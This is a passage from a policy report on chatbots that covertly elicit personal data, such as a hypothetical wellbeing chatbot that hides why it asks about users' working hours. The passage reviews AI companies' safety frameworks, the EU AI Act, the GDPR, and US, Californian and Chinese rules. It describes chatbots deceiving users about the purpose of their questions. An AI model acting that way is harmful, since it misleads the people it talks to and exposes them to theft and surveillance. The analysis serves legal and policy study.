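Enforcement depends on what the AI companies notice. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated systems and human review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic catches covert data collection. The instructions behind the dating-app personas looked like those of an ordinary companion service, and a wellbeing chatbot has an even more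 plausible reason to ask about someone's day. If the company behind a chatbot ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have no account to close.

### Manipulation in the safety frameworks

Large developers also publish safety frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, usually by defining thresholds of ability.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four areas of risk. The highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion and kept three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm.

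Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Another safety researcher, who asked not to be named, thought OpenAI could reasonably handle the problem through its terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this didn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Testing is difficult, as laboratories' inconclusive results on manipulation show, but that is also a reason to improve the tests.

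By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security for such models, because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has other defences. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

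OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of European rules. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't detect the influence. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the law.

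OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the EU code and a California law, so it includes harmful manipulation. The framework sets three levels each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

Anthropic has made a similar change. Its December 2025 announcement of its framework for complying with such laws didn't list harmful manipulation, but the framework now covers it, according to Anthropic (2026). The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for harmful manipulation.

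None of these frameworks would stop the wellbeing chatbot. They address a model's power to change beliefs or behavior on a large scale, and none sets a threshold for getting information out of people. The harm would also be too small and scattered to qualify. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If burglars used the chatbot's data to steal $1,000 from each victim, they would need a million victims to reach $1 billion, and separate burglaries would be unlikely to count as a single incident.

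### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some manipulative systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban requires all of the following:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
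- Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The wellbeing chatbot deceives Marta about why it is asking, and she probably wouldn't share her working hours if she knew they were for sale. Harm is harder to establish. Selling the hours to burglars would very likely count as harm, but selling them to a mattress company probably wouldn't. The company that runs the chatbot could also claim not to know what its buyers do with the data.

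Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. An amendment in July gave providers of existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay doesn't apply to the chatbot requirement.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI fairly strictly. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions doesn't satisfy it, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". One clear notice is usually enough, but a chatbot that talks to distressed people or encourages emotional attachment will probably need to repeat it. The duty also covers systems built on open-source models.

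AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone, must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If this rule applied to the wellbeing chatbot, Marta would learn the company's name but not why it wanted to know her hours.

Article 50(1) also does not cover conversations in which a person properly reviews and sends what the model writes. The European Commission treats that person as the one having the conversation. The consulting emails to American officials, if someone sent them by hand, would have needed no AI notice even under European law. For the same reason, the Syrian recruiter's messages would not need a notice either.

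Disclosure also offers limited protection against elicitation. Participants in the London trial knew they were talking to a chatbot and still told it about their lives. The duty to disclose would have better protected users of the dating apps, who paid for messages because they thought a person was writing them.

### Purpose and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the wellbeing chatbot much better because it regulates the purpose of collecting data. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, collect no more than those purposes require, and not use the data in ways incompatible with them. Article 13 requires the organisation to tell people, when it collects data from them, who it is, why it wants the data and who will receive it.

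The wellbeing company breaks nearly all of these rules, whether or not anyone can prove that Marta's home was burgled. Her employer and working hours are personal data, the chatbot conceals why it collects them, and advice on sleep rarely requires knowing which plant someone works at. The company couldn't rely on her consent, because consent under the GDPR must be informed. If the chatbot also stores what she says about her health, stricter rules on health data apply.

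The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for having no proper legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age checks. The authority made no finding that Replika had secretly pursued particular facts, but the case shows that a regulator can use the GDPR against a foreign company whose chatbot people confide in.

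The regulation is less useful against an individual. It doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a curious stranger in the dog group would have no duty to explain the questions. A burglar couldn't plausibly claim that exemption, but would probably ignore the duty.

### American law

The United States has no general federal law requiring a company to tell people why it collects their data. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the narrower law that deals most directly with elicitation. It makes it a crime to obtain a bank customer's financial information by making false statements to the bank or the customer. The law doesn't cover selling information about someone's working hours. It might well apply if the chatbot lied to Marta about why it wanted her account details, the method used to get other information under the Beijing trial's "deceive" strategy. A chatbot that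 got her to mention her savings without lying probably wouldn't break the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. An omission can count as deception if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about a fact that matters to their choice. In 2023 the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. The wellbeing company may have made no such promise, but failing to disclose that it sells what users tell it looks like a material omission.

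Disclosing a practice deep in its terms might not protect a company from legal action. In 2009 the retailer Sears settled FTC charges over software that tracked customers' online activity. Sears had disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long licence agreement.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

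California has two laws specifically about chatbots. The first, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not cover someone who used a bot posing as a human to learn where people work.

The other law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and follow extra rules for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The wellbeing chatbot might qualify as a companion if it formed a lasting relationship with users. However, as passed in 2025, the law doesn't restrict what a companion may ask or require it to explain why it is asking.

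### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator came closest to banning elicitation by name. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Among other things, the draft prohibited these services from inducing users to reveal secret or sensitive information, or extracting it from them. It separately banned using emotional traps to push people into unreasonable decisions.

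Unlike Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the draft's ban on extracting information doesn't require proof of significant harm. Its scope depends on how the regulator interprets the Chinese phrase for secret or sensitive information, which also suggests official secrets. If the regulator interprets the phrase narrowly, the ban would protect information about a government engineer's work but not about Marta's routine. The draft isn't binding, so the wording of the final rules matters more.

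### Official secrets

A 2017 directive requires Americans with security clearances to report attempts to elicit from them classified information, or other information that the law forbids them to disclose, "regardless of means". Questions from a chatbot would therefore count. Federal rules also require cleared contractors to report suspicious contacts with their employees, such as efforts to gain unauthorised access to classified information.

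Employees can report only what they notice, but their combined reports can reveal a pattern that no single employee would see. If five engineers from the same firm report the same friendly recruiter, investigators have a reason to look closer.

Many useful facts aren't classified either. Suppose several engineers at a defence firm used the wellbeing chatbot and complained about working every weekend until March. None of them would have revealed a secret or had an obvious reason to report the conversation, but a foreign intelligence service might guess that a project had a deadline in March.

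### Exceptions for police and intelligence agencies

Many of these rules have exceptions for governments. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its disclosure duty also doesn't cover systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The European Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. The authorising law must specify when such use is allowed and protect other people's rights, but it doesn't have to name the particular system. A chatbot that the public uses to report crimes must still disclose that it is an AI.

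The exception removes only the duty to disclose. Police in Europe would still need a legal basis to use a chatbot that befriends student protesters, like the one the makers of Overwatch proposed in the United States. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) has no exception for police, but its requirement of significant harm would be just as hard to meet.

The GDPR doesn't cover national security or police investigations. A separate EU directive governs police data and lets countries delay or withhold notice to a suspect when it would obstruct an investigation. In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act exempts law enforcement agencies from its ban on obtaining customers' financial information under false pretenses.

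AI companies also make exceptions to their policies. OpenAI allows intelligence, national security and police uses only after reviewing and approving them. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. Google's policy allows exceptions when substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Someone targeted by an approved operation cannot know what the company and the agency agreed to.

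### Where enforcement is missing

No regulator seems to have publicly penalised anyone for using a chatbot to elicit information covertly. The EU's disclosure duty is only four months old, so the lack of cases under it means little, but its ban on manipulative systems has applied for almost two years.

One reason may be that elicitation produces few complaints. A fraud victim eventually notices that money is missing, but Marta might never connect a burglary with a helpful conversation about sleep. Regulators that wait for complaints will miss many cases.

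Regulators could look for evidence themselves by posing as users, telling a chatbot about a job at an invented company, and watching whether that company's name turned up in data offered for sale. European data protection authorities can also order a company to hand over information they need, which could include a system prompt. Both methods require regulators to already have a suspect, and neither would help much against an anonymous operator in a country that won't cooperate.

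### Restricting the model, the use or the operator

People who want stronger rules disagree about where to apply them. One approach is to restrict models that are too good at manipulating people, which is the idea behind safety thresholds. This can prevent harm without relying on catching each misuse. It is also the only approach that can do much about open-weight models, because it applies before release. Etzioni's and Mowshowitz's objections to dropping persuasion from OpenAI's framework support at least continuing to measure how well models persuade.

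For elicitation, however, this approach may have come too late. The London trial used open-weight models from 2024, which anyone can still download. A threshold could prevent the release of a model much better at elicitation, but developers would first need a sound way to measure that skill. Restricting the skill could also make models worse at honest interviewing.

A ban on harmful uses avoids that drawback by regulating the purpose of a question instead of the ability to ask it. OpenAI follows this reasoning in preferring to monitor use after release, as did the researcher who defended its decision on persuasion. But the approach works only if somebody can discover the purpose, and a single conversation may not reveal it.

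The remaining option is to put duties on the operator that deploys the chatbot. The operator writes the system prompt, receives the answers and knows what they are for, so it can best explain their purpose. Regulators can demand its records and fine it, and honest clinics and researchers can comply by telling people what they intend to do with the answers. The GDPR already works largely this way. The main objection is that criminals and spies won't comply, and well-meaning small developers will have more paperwork.

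The disagreement is partly about who causes most of the harm. Duties on operators look best if it comes mainly from identifiable companies. In that case, requiring a chatbot to state the purpose of personal questions when it asks them would close the gap that AI disclosure leaves. Such a rule would achieve little if most of the harm comes from criminals or foreign intelligence services running their own models. Limits on releasing more capable models might then help, but only if those models are much better at elicitation than those already available. The recorded cases include both kinds of operator, but there are too few to show which does more harm.

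The case for placing duties on the operator is strong for the wellbeing chatbot. The company could lose customers, it has assets that a court can reach, and its conduct is unlawful in Europe whatever model it uses. In the United States, the outcome would depend more on what the company had promised and whether the FTC chose to act.
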